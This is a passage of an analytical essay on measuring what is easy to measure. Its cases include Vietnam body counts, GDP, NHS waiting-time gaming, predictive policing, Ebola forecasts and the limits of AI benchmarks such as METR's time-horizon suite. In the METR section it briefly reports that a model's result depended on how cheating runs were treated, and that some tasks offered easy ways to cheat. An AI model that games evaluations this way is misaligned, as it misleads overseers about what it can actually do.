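where pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the centre. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and AI papers covered less ground in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

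According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This goes beyond the result, because the figure is a difference in distance between two sets of papers, not a share of topics lost. AI papers are also less than 1 percent of the total, and the other papers still exist, so science as a whole has narrowed only if AI users would otherwise have written about a wider range of subjects. Part of the gap may also arise because papers that share a technique use similar words, which would place them closer together on the map. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other technique, such as electron microscopy, would help to show how much this matters.

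Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Ten papers that cite the same original form 45 pairs that could be linked by a citation. If 9 of those pairs were linked when the original was a non-AI paper, about 7 would be linked when it was an AI paper. The researchers think this happens because many scientists work on the same popular problem without building on each other's work.

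Individual scientists appear to gain from using AI. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But successful scientists may be more likely to take up AI. When Hao and colleagues compared people with similar records in their first three years, those who then adopted AI were publishing only 9.61 percent more papers by their tenth year than those who did not, and receiving 24.45 percent more citations. This smaller gain is still a reason for scientists to use AI.

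*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, depending on how scientists used it. The two findings are compatible because papers can be novel individually but cover a narrow range of topics together. If a hundred laboratories each applied a new image-recognition method to a different kind of medical scan, every paper would be new, but all of them would be about scans.

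Hao and colleagues suggest that scientists are moving "under the lamp post" of data-rich subjects. To test this, they counted words such as "data" and "dataset" in each topic's titles and abstracts, and compared the count with the share of the topic's papers that used AI. The correlation was 0.24 for the period up to 2014, 0.36 for 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then. A topic's earlier citations and its funding each had a correlation below 0.1 with AI use.

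This is weak evidence that readily available data causes the narrowing. Papers that use AI are likely to mention datasets whether or not their topic has unusually good data, so the count of mentions may partly measure AI use itself. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation between topics. The researchers also divided topics into ten levels of data abundance and found that AI papers covered a narrower range within every level, so differences in data between topics cannot explain all of the gap. They acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. A stronger test would track a group of topics before and after the release of a large dataset on one of them, to see whether scientists who use AI moved to that topic from the others.

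## Cases in war, economics and public services

Unlike the patients whose extra heartbeats doctors counted, soldiers, hospital managers and police officers often gain from a good figure, because the officials who read it also decide on their promotion. In government, a streetlight effect can therefore turn into a case of Goodhart's law.

### Bodies and hamlets in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam could not tell from a map whether they were winning, because the war had no front line. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), an Army officer's dissertation that later became a book, describes how hard staff officers found it to choose useful measures for such a war.

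General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, planned to win by killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Units could count bodies after a battle, so body counts became a standard measure of progress. Suppose the enemy gained 6,000 recruits a month and American units reported 7,000 enemy dead, but 1,000 of those deaths were civilians and another 1,000 were made up. Commanders would believe the enemy was shrinking by 1,000 a month when it was growing by 1,000. Even an accurate count would not have shown whether North Vietnam was close to giving up, or whether villagers supported the government in Saigon.

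Senior officers in the Vietnam War pressed for high body counts, and many units inflated them. Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy* cites a poll of generals who had commanded in Vietnam, in which 61 percent said the count was "often inflated". It adds that the pressure gave units a reason to include civilians.

Writers disagree about how far Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, relied on these figures. *How data wrecked American warfare* (Pimentel, 2025) gives the popular view that McNamara thought the right data could solve any problem, and that he described victory to reporters in body counts and kill ratios. The introduction to an interview with Daddis on the Oxford University Press blog says that McNamara's "whiz kids" emphasised what they could count over morale and popular support. However, the publisher's description of Daddis's 2011 book says that the conventional wisdom,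 that the Army used body counts as its only measure, oversimplifies the story. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, draws on the book to argue that Westmoreland knew the count's limits and used many other measures, and that the worst inaccuracies and incentives arose in the field.

This is better evidence about Westmoreland's headquarters than about McNamara. Some of the generals in the poll blamed the "incredible interest" that men like these two took in the body count. Both accounts could be right. Even if a leader reads twenty measures, a captain who wants promotion will report bodies if the leader always asks about them first.

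The Americans also tried to measure control of the countryside. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, more than 250 district advisers graded how securely the government held the hamlets. This was harder than counting bodies, but closer to what commanders needed to know. But most advisers knew too little of the language and culture to judge, and they were grading a programme they worked on. One frustrated officer wished that people's ears would light up when the Americans had won their hearts or minds. Officials also invented friendly militias on paper and ignored insurgent activity, until the charts showed nearly the whole countryside as pacified.

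*The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (Bithorn, 2014) still called for commanders in Afghanistan to adopt a similar system, because their own figures were mostly about enemy activity. A rough estimate of popular support can be more useful than an exact count of attacks, if the people making the estimate have no reason to inflate it.

### National income and welfare

In the early 1930s the US Senate wanted to know how much damage the Depression had done. The economist Simon Kuznets led the study, and his 1934 report, *National Income, 1929–32*, showed that the country's income had fallen by about half in three years. He could add up wages, profits and rents, but he left out housework, which has no market price. Kuznets warned that Congress could scarcely infer the nation's welfare from the total, because it did not show who received the income or how unpleasant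 it was to earn.

Governments later adopted a related figure, gross domestic product (GDP), as their main measure of economic success. GDP is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Suppose that, of ten households, nine earn $20,000 each and one earns $120,000, for a total of $300,000. The next year the nine earn $19,000 each and the other earns $150,000. The total has risen by 7 percent, although nine of the ten households are poorer.

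In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report recommended more attention to household income and its distribution, unpaid work, health and whether present living standards can last. It suggested that better measures might have tempered the euphoria before the financial crisis, but did not claim they would have prevented it. That suggestion is hard to test. Figures on house prices and debt were available before the crisis, and officials who ignored those might have ignored a new index too.

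The commission wanted to supplement GDP, and there are good reasons to keep it. A finance ministry needs to know how much the economy produces to forecast tax revenue. GDP also weights goods by their market prices, while anyone who builds an index of welfare has to decide how much income an extra year of life is worth. If one country is richer and another healthier, that decision can determine which ranks higher. A minister falls for the streetlight effect by citing GDP growth as proof that most people are living better, rather than as a measure of production.

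### Waiting times in English hospitals

Long waits had been a chronic problem in England's National Health Service (NHS) for 40 years, and ministers wanted to shorten them. From 2001 they published a star rating for each NHS organisation, calculated from about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. Managers who did badly risked public shame and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". The table compares the improvements that NHS organisations reported with some of the gaming that came to light.

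| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by early 2003 even the worst managed nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
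| No patient waits over 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody was waiting that long by March 2003 | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of the 41 organisations they checked |

The other countries of the United Kingdom provide the best evidence that the targets worked. They had no star ratings, and their waits did not generally improve. In March 2003, 10 percent of patients on the waiting list in Scotland had waited over a year, compared with 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

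But much of the English data came from the organisations that the government was rating. In 2004–05 they reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent under four hours in the department, while only 77 percent of patients said so in a survey, up from 69 percent two years earlier. The survey therefore also showed an improvement, though a much smaller one than the one in the official figures.

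The targets also harmed patients whose care they did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between star ratings and the clinical quality of adult intensive care.

The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the London School of Economics, had "no doubt" that the system worked, because waits fell sharply and steadily. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, since nobody systematically audited the figures to show how much of the gain was genuine. The comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland makes it likely that waits did fall a good deal. It is still unclear whether patients were better off overall, because shortening the waits made care worse for some of them.

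### Arrest records and patrols

Police departments want to send patrols where there is the most crime, but they can count only the crimes that people report or officers discover. PredPol, an American company, sold software that used such records to choose areas for patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) asked what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used its algorithm for drug crime. Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm the city's 2010 records, had it predict crime in 2011 and compared its predictions with a map of drug use estimated from survey and census data, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

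Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that police had recorded 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than in other areas. The algorithm sent officers back to places they already went, and The Markup (2021) notes that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* describes the resulting feedback loop, in which officers make more arrests where the software sends them, which makes the software more likely to send them there again.

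Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and every patrol finds five. A department with ten patrols sends six to the first district and four to the second, so it records 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second. If it then divides next month's patrols in proportion to the records, it will again send six and four. The split will seem justified every month, although both districts have the same number of offences. If the department instead sends all ten patrols to the district with more recorded offences, the second district will appear to have no drug crime.

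When the man looking for his keys doesn't find them under the lamp, he learns that they are somewhere else. But these patrols always find offences, because both districts have plenty, so the department can't tell from this which district has more. It could correct the error by dividing the offences found in each district by the number of patrols sent there, which gives five per patrol in both. It could also occasionally patrol places that the software did not choose.

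PredPol told Mic that it did not predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The company in effect accepted that drug records are unreliable, but Lum and Isaac had tested a use that it said it avoided. The Markup adds that they did not study actual predictions made for a police force, and that few independent researchers had, because companies withheld their raw data. Records of burglary and car theft depend less on patrols, since victims usually report those crimes, so the feedback should be weaker for them. However, people in some neighbourhoods are more willing to call the police than people in others.

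### Forecasts of the Ebola epidemic

In The New Republic, an ethnographer cited the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa as an example of the streetlight effect. The ethnographer claims that models using "big data" consistently overestimated the spread of the disease and underestimated local efforts to control it, but doesn't name any model or dataset.

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no additional response overestimated the number of cases. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) was written for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, which needed to plan the response. It forecast 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed,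 or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later compared the uncorrected forecast with cases reported by 27 December 2014. The forecast for Liberia was about 28 times too high, at 226,000 cases against 8,012 reported, but the forecast for Sierra Leone was too low, at 7,600 against 9,409.

Reported cases in Liberia had been doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over 120 days, cases grow 64-fold if they double every 20 days and 256-fold if they double every 15, so a small error in the growth rate causes a large error in a long forecast. Meltzer and colleagues warned that changes in behaviour could alter the trend, and suggested that it might be better to forecast no more than about three months ahead.

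The claim about big data is mostly wrong. In 54 of the 66 studies, the only Ebola data came from public sources, typically totals of reported cases or virus genomes, and the CDC's model was a spreadsheet. Researchers wanted mobile phone companies' records, which show how people travel. But Wesolowski, Buckee and colleagues (2014), in *Containing the Ebola Outbreak*, had none from the affected countries and built their travel models with records from Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Kenya. Erikson (2018), in *Cell Phones ≠ Self and Other Problems with Big Data*, found that a later attempt to track contagious people in Sierra Leone with phone records did not work.

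The claim about local responses has more support. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues explain in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (2017) that national totals hid how quickly local outbreaks levelled off, partly because people changed their behaviour. In Guéckédou, the district of Guinea where the epidemic most likely began, growth was already slower than exponential before any large-scale intervention there. District-level figures became public only in November 2014, so it was reasonable for modellers to use national totals before then, as long as they stated the limits of their forecasts.

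Chowell and colleagues also think the dire forecasts probably prompted the strong international response. If so, some of the gap between forecast and outcome is due to that response, and comparing the two numbers can't show how much.

### What rewards changed

The table separates problems that existed from the start from those that appeared once people gained from the figures.

| Measure | At the start | Once people gained from a good figure |
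|---|---|---|
| Body counts | Streetlight effect, when commanders treated enemy dead as progress in the war | Goodhart's law, as units inflated the counts |
| Hamlet grades | A weak measure of a relevant target, but not an easy one | Probably Goodhart's law, since officials also made the charts look better |
| GDP | Streetlight effect, when politicians treat it as welfare | Usually little change, because independent statisticians gain nothing from a high figure |
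| NHS waiting times | A useful measure of one part of care | Goodhart's law, as managers changed records and neglected other patients |
| Drug arrests | Streetlight effect, which the patrols then reinforce | The feedback needs no reward |
| Ebola case totals | Poor coverage, with few alternatives | No reward involved |

Only the body count clearly began as a streetlight effect and became a case of Goodhart's law. Waiting times were a sensible measure until managers' jobs depended on them, although treating the star ratings as a guide to all of a hospital's care was also a streetlight effect. Removing the threat of dismissal would probably have made the hospital figures more accurate. Body counts would also have become more accurate if the Army had stopped rewarding high ones, but they still wouldn't have shown whom the villagers supported.

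### The case for crude numbers

Critics of a crude figure need to compare it with what people would otherwise use. Before Kuznets's report, officials had to judge the Depression from share prices, railway freight and patchy figures on industrial output. Without body counts, officials in Washington would have had to rely on commanders who wanted to report success. The usual alternative to crime software is officers' own judgement, which also depends on where they have patrolled. In randomised experiments in Los Angeles, an algorithm correctly predicted about twice as much crime as the best existing practice.

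Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. According to the public inquiry, statistical monitoring of deaths in doctors' practices would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood point out that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. Historical records could expose him because he had not known that anyone would use them to monitor deaths.

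Bevan and Hood do not want to abandon targets, because the alternatives, such as direct orders from the centre, have problems of their own. They recommend auditing the data, making the timing or method of assessment less predictable, and sending inspectors to talk to people. In the 1990s, children were dying at a very high rate after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the staff were distressed by it. Bevan and Hood think a visit might have uncovered the problem in a way that statistics alone could not.

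## Which AI abilities get tested

People who build an AI benchmark choose both the tasks and the scoring, and they can favour what is easy to measure in either choice. Officials who set waiting-time targets chose what to count but had no control over which patients fell ill. Some of the bias in benchmarks is hard to avoid, because a task has to meet several practical requirements before anyone can use it to compare systems.

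### How a task gets into a benchmark

A benchmark based on the job of an accountant at a small building firm would leave out most of what she does. In one month she might match invoices to payments, prepare the annual accounts, ring a supplier about a missing delivery note, decide whether to give more time to a customer who is late paying, and talk the owner out of buying a second lorry.

The designer first has to write down each task and what counts as finishing it. This is easy for the invoices but hard for the conversation about the lorry, because what the accountant should say next depends on how the owner reacts. Tests therefore leave out most dealings with other people, and any work in which people find out what they want as they go along.

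The task also has to be self-contained, so that every system starts with the same information. An accountant may know that one customer always pays late in August, although no file mentions it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real work draws on such background, but that its own tasks are written not to require any. Preparing a self-contained task also removes some of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that a designer who supplies the right documents has already done the work of selecting them. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real software faults, begins with a snapshot of the code and ends before code review and release.

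The task also has to be short, because a designer who wants to compare AI systems with people has to pay people to do the same work, and the annual accounts might take the accountant three weeks. At $100 an hour, timing three people costs $150 on a half-hour task and $12,000 on a 40-hour task, so one long task costs as much as 80 short ones.

Tests also have to be quick and inexpensive to run. METR makes six attempts at every task, or roughly 1,000 runs per model, which usually takes at least one or two weeks. Long professional tasks cost more. Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51 per task on a recent benchmark called GDPx, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. These limits rule out many tasks that need laboratory equipment or a paid human partner, as well as tasks whose results take months to arrive, such as finding out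 whether a customer with an overdue bill ever pays.

Finally, a program usually has to be able to grade the answer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the typical designer as choosing items that are clearly answerable and have verifiable answers. A program can check matched invoices against a key, but two sensible accountants could disagree about the lorry. Even when a program can grade a task, it may ignore part of it. In one example from Hua and colleagues, a system has to upload a file of user records. Six tests check that its program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none checks the records themselves, which affect whether anyone could use the work.

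Some benchmark designers also discard questions that AI can already answer. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only those that five chosen models all failed. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of all questions, and whether A answers a question correctly is unrelated to whether B does. If a designer keeps only the questions that A fails, A scores 0 and B scores 50 percent, although they are equally good.

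These requirements are sensible because nobody can fairly compare two systems on a task that changes each time or has no agreed answer. The streetlight effect occurs when someone takes a high score on the invoices as proof that AI can do accounting.

### How much of human work the benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared the American labour market with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The benchmarks contained 72,342 tasks, and the researchers had a language model match a sample of them to O\*NET, a US government database of what people do at work in 1,016 occupations. When they checked 90 of the matches by hand, agreement was about 90 percent.

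Programming dominates the benchmarks, although computer and mathematical jobs make up only 7.6 percent of American employment. Several neglected fields also consist mainly of work at a computer, so the physical nature of other jobs doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
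| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues say these account for less than 5 percent of employment, though their separate figures of 3.1 and 2.4 percent add up to 5.5 percent. The benchmarks hardly test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. Outside computing, business and office work, the researchers found few tasks with more than about six steps.

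Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5 percent of the categories in the researchers' classification of fields and 85.4 percent of those in their classification of skills. These figures are high estimates, because a single task is enough to count a category as covered. A covered category can also have gaps. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis, co-written by Kraft, of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places.

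Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to verify. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they did not measure how convenient each field was. Benchmark designers are often programmers and may simply test the work they know. They may also expect better software skills to help in other fields, as the researchers acknowledge. The study includes only benchmarks for agents, so the tiny share for law doesn't count exam-style tests of legal knowledge.

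Low coverage limits what even an excellent score can tell anyone. Let c be the share of a job that a benchmark covers and s the system's success rate on that share. Without any information about the rest, its success on the whole job must lie between

c × s and c × s + (1 − c).

If a benchmark covers 20 percent of the accountant's job and a system succeeds on 95 percent of that part, it succeeds on at least 0.2 × 0.95 = 19 percent of the whole job and at most 19 + 80 = 99 percent, depending on how well it does the untested part. A perfect score would only move the range to 20–100 percent, which is just as wide. A benchmark that covered half the job, with the same 95 percent success rate, would narrow it to 47.5–97.5 percent. Developers who compete for the last few points on a narrow benchmark therefore do almost nothing to reduce this uncertainty.

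### METR runs short of long tasks

A benchmark can also become less useful as AI systems improve, because they pass nearly everything in it. METR has had this problem with its time-horizon tests, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system becomes likely to fail. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them, records how long the successful ones take, and fits a curve to each system's results:

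P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

where t is the human time and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for that system. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which the system should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the system can work alone for two hours, and METR warns that it doesn't apply to all kinds of intellectual work.

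METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if it has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, in a suite of 228, and changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

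If a suite has four tasks longer than 16 hours and a system completes two of them, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. More attempts at the same four tasks would show how well it does on them, but very little about other long tasks. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

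Human time is also only a proxy for how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a reader of METR's chart could easily think they were equal advances.

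Esposito and Zhang describe the general problem with a simple model. How well a question separates the best AI systems is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is now the ability of the leading systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have been able to prepare for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. As systems improve, the easy questions stop distinguishing between them, and designers need harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of these rises ever faster, because few people can write them. They support this with pay data from micro1, a platform for such experts. The data fit the assumption but don't show how quickly the cost will rise.

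METR has since turned to different tasks. Its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five, one of which required the model to reason about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

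Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff had to spend time grading the designs themselves, because a program could not, and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Training on tasks that a program can score

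AI developers can use the program that scores a benchmark-like task to train a system, which makes the system better at tasks of that kind. By contrast, a biologist who works only on genes that are easy to study doesn't make those genes more important.

AI developers use reinforcement learning to improve a system's abilities. The system attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A program that can score thousands of answers cheaply is therefore valuable for both testing and training, so the abilities that are easiest to measure are also among the easiest to improve.

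This differs from the usual case of Goodhart's law, because the system may really get better at the tasks, but its success on them becomes an unreliable guide to its success on others. Suppose a system succeeds on 40 percent of tasks that a program can score and 40 percent of tasks that a program can't score. Training raises these rates to 90 and 55 percent. Anyone who assumes that the two rates are still equal will overestimate the system's success on the second kind of task by 35 percentage points.

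The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay from 2025, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes a few seconds
- it is possible to check many at once
- the check closely tracks real quality
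- solutions can be ranked from better to worse

Wei expects AI to become much better at tasks that are slow to do but quick to check, such as solving a sudoku. It would improve less at tasks that are hard to check, such as proposing a healthy diet, because finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years, even though proposing it takes a moment. This would give AI a "jagged edge" of ability.

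He supports his law by noting that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. This is weak evidence, because he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If nearly all well-known tests are easy to verify, nearly all the solved ones will be too, even if being easy to verify did not help AI solve them. A fair comparison would also have to include tests that are hard to grade.

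A few such comparisons now exist. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Its November results fit the same pattern, and are particularly useful for the philosophical arguments because people attempted the same task and did better. But a gap at one date doesn't show that training caused it. Judgement might be harder for AI for other reasons, and AI judgement might have been just as far behind before reinforcement learning became common.

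Growth rates are better evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that, in real internal work, their systems can handle only much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. This is what we would expect if ability grows fastest where scoring is easy. But the growth data cover only a few months at one company, and internal work differs from a benchmark in other ways, such as how much background a system needs.

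A more direct test would train a model with reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks and have people grade its other work before and after. If the other work improved nearly as much as the scored tasks, the training would have produced a general gain. Without this comparison, it is reasonable to believe that automatically scored tasks have benefited more, since developers can train on them directly, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

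Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests in advance. For example, an accountant could write a detailed marking scheme for advice about buying lorries. A system could then train on it, but it would learn only what the accountant had thought to include.

### Do scores rise together?

If AI systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, a few narrow tests may be enough to track general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this idea for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each system's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which gives the idea some support. But the trends were at different levels, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

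A general trend justifies some confidence about untested tasks. In the accounting example, suppose the system's success rate on the untested 80 percent of the job is no higher than on the tested part, and at least half as high. Its success rate on the whole job is then between 57 and 95 percent, a much narrower range than the 19 to 99 percent possible without that assumption.

But correlated scores don't establish such limits, because a correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are. If three successive systems score 20, 50 and 80 percent on one test and 2, 5 and 8 percent on another, the correlation is perfect, yet the third system still fails almost everything on the second test. Newer systems also tend to have had more computing power and better training, so their scores could rise together even if developers had trained separately for each test. Comparing systems released at about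 the same time would reduce this problem. It would not show how well systems do work that never gets into a benchmark, because the tests in the index have passed much the same filters.

METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic shows how much this matters. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR concluded overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

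Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) limits its claim to progress "as measured by scores on well-specified tests". Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* likewise limits the finding to tasks "that we can easily measure", but its first heading is "AI is now building AI twice as fast". Readers who remember only the heading will think the result applies to AI in general. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine most of the reasoning themselves.

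### Attempts to test more kinds of work

Designers have responded to narrow older benchmarks by building broader or harder ones. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, uses tasks from many occupations and has industry experts judge the results, so the tasks don't need answers that a program can check. In Wang and colleagues' study, GDPval's 220 tasks covered 47.8 percent of the field categories and 58.5 percent of the skill categories, while SWE-bench, with ten times as many tasks, covered 13.0 and 17.1 percent. Hua and colleagues quote OpenAI's launch result, in which experts rated 47.6 percent of the work of Claude Opus 4.1, then the best model but now several generations old, as at least equal to a professional's.

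The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from freelance projects, so it is closer to work that someone would pay for. Wang and colleagues had only nine of its tasks, and these covered 21.7 percent of the field categories and 17.1 percent of the skills. A realistic test can still have low coverage, especially when each task is a substantial project.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject sampling tasks by occupation. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent, and Tamindir reports that every model scored zero in law.

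Kan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree more about what to measure than about the facts. An investor who wants to know where AI will earn money soonest may be right to ignore most occupations, but a government that wants to know whose jobs are at risk can't, so the two need different measures of coverage. GDPx also warrants caution because fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote its tasks, so its fields may partly reflect where such data is already for sale. In addition, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the benchmark, thinks that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which case 12 percent understates what the models can do.

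ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently they learn what to do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that included features from its developer, and 62.7 percent with the standard software that the organisers use for all models. The second score is fairer for comparing companies. Both are high for a test of new situations, but the puzzles are still self-contained and a program can score them. The organisers say that such closed environments do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

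OpenAI has also tried to test AI on everyday tasks. Its researchers began with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked about 4,000 ChatGPT users what help they wanted, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. About 100 users wrote tasks and marking schemes. Astra scored 80 percent overall, compared with 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

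This is a large improvement at tasks that used to be too vague to score, and it counts against the view that AI gets better only at mathematics and programming. However, the improvement may come partly from training on such evaluations, since AI companies use standardised evaluations to train their models, according to the same report. Starting from time-use surveys is a good way to find out what matters before asking what is easy to test. But the people who chose the tasks were already ChatGPT users, and OpenAI required them to show that they were experts or knew what a right answer looked like. That makes the marking more reliable but excludes people who need help because they can't tell good advice from bad.

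## What benchmark scores say about real work

A benchmark with the right tasks can still mislead people if its scores don't track the result they want. Suppose a test asks for a firm's annual accounts, but the scoring program checks only that the totals balance. A system could get full marks for accounts that a tax office would reject. Researchers estimate the size of such gaps by measuring the same kind of work in two ways and comparing the results.

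### What a maths score measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate it with GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school maths word problems. A problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 trays of 8 and selling 70, and a program would accept only 26 as correct. The designers wanted to measure multi-step reasoning, but a system could fail because it multiplied wrongly, or succeed because the question was in its training data. Scores fell significantly when researchers tried new questions of the same kind, so training data had probably inflated the original scores.

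Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but want more clarity when people use its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". As with school tests, a score's validity depends on what people use it to show, since a system that can do a ten-year-old's maths homework may be unable to check a legal argument.

A team of 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31 percent of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers could not tell whether a two-point lead was due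 to chance.

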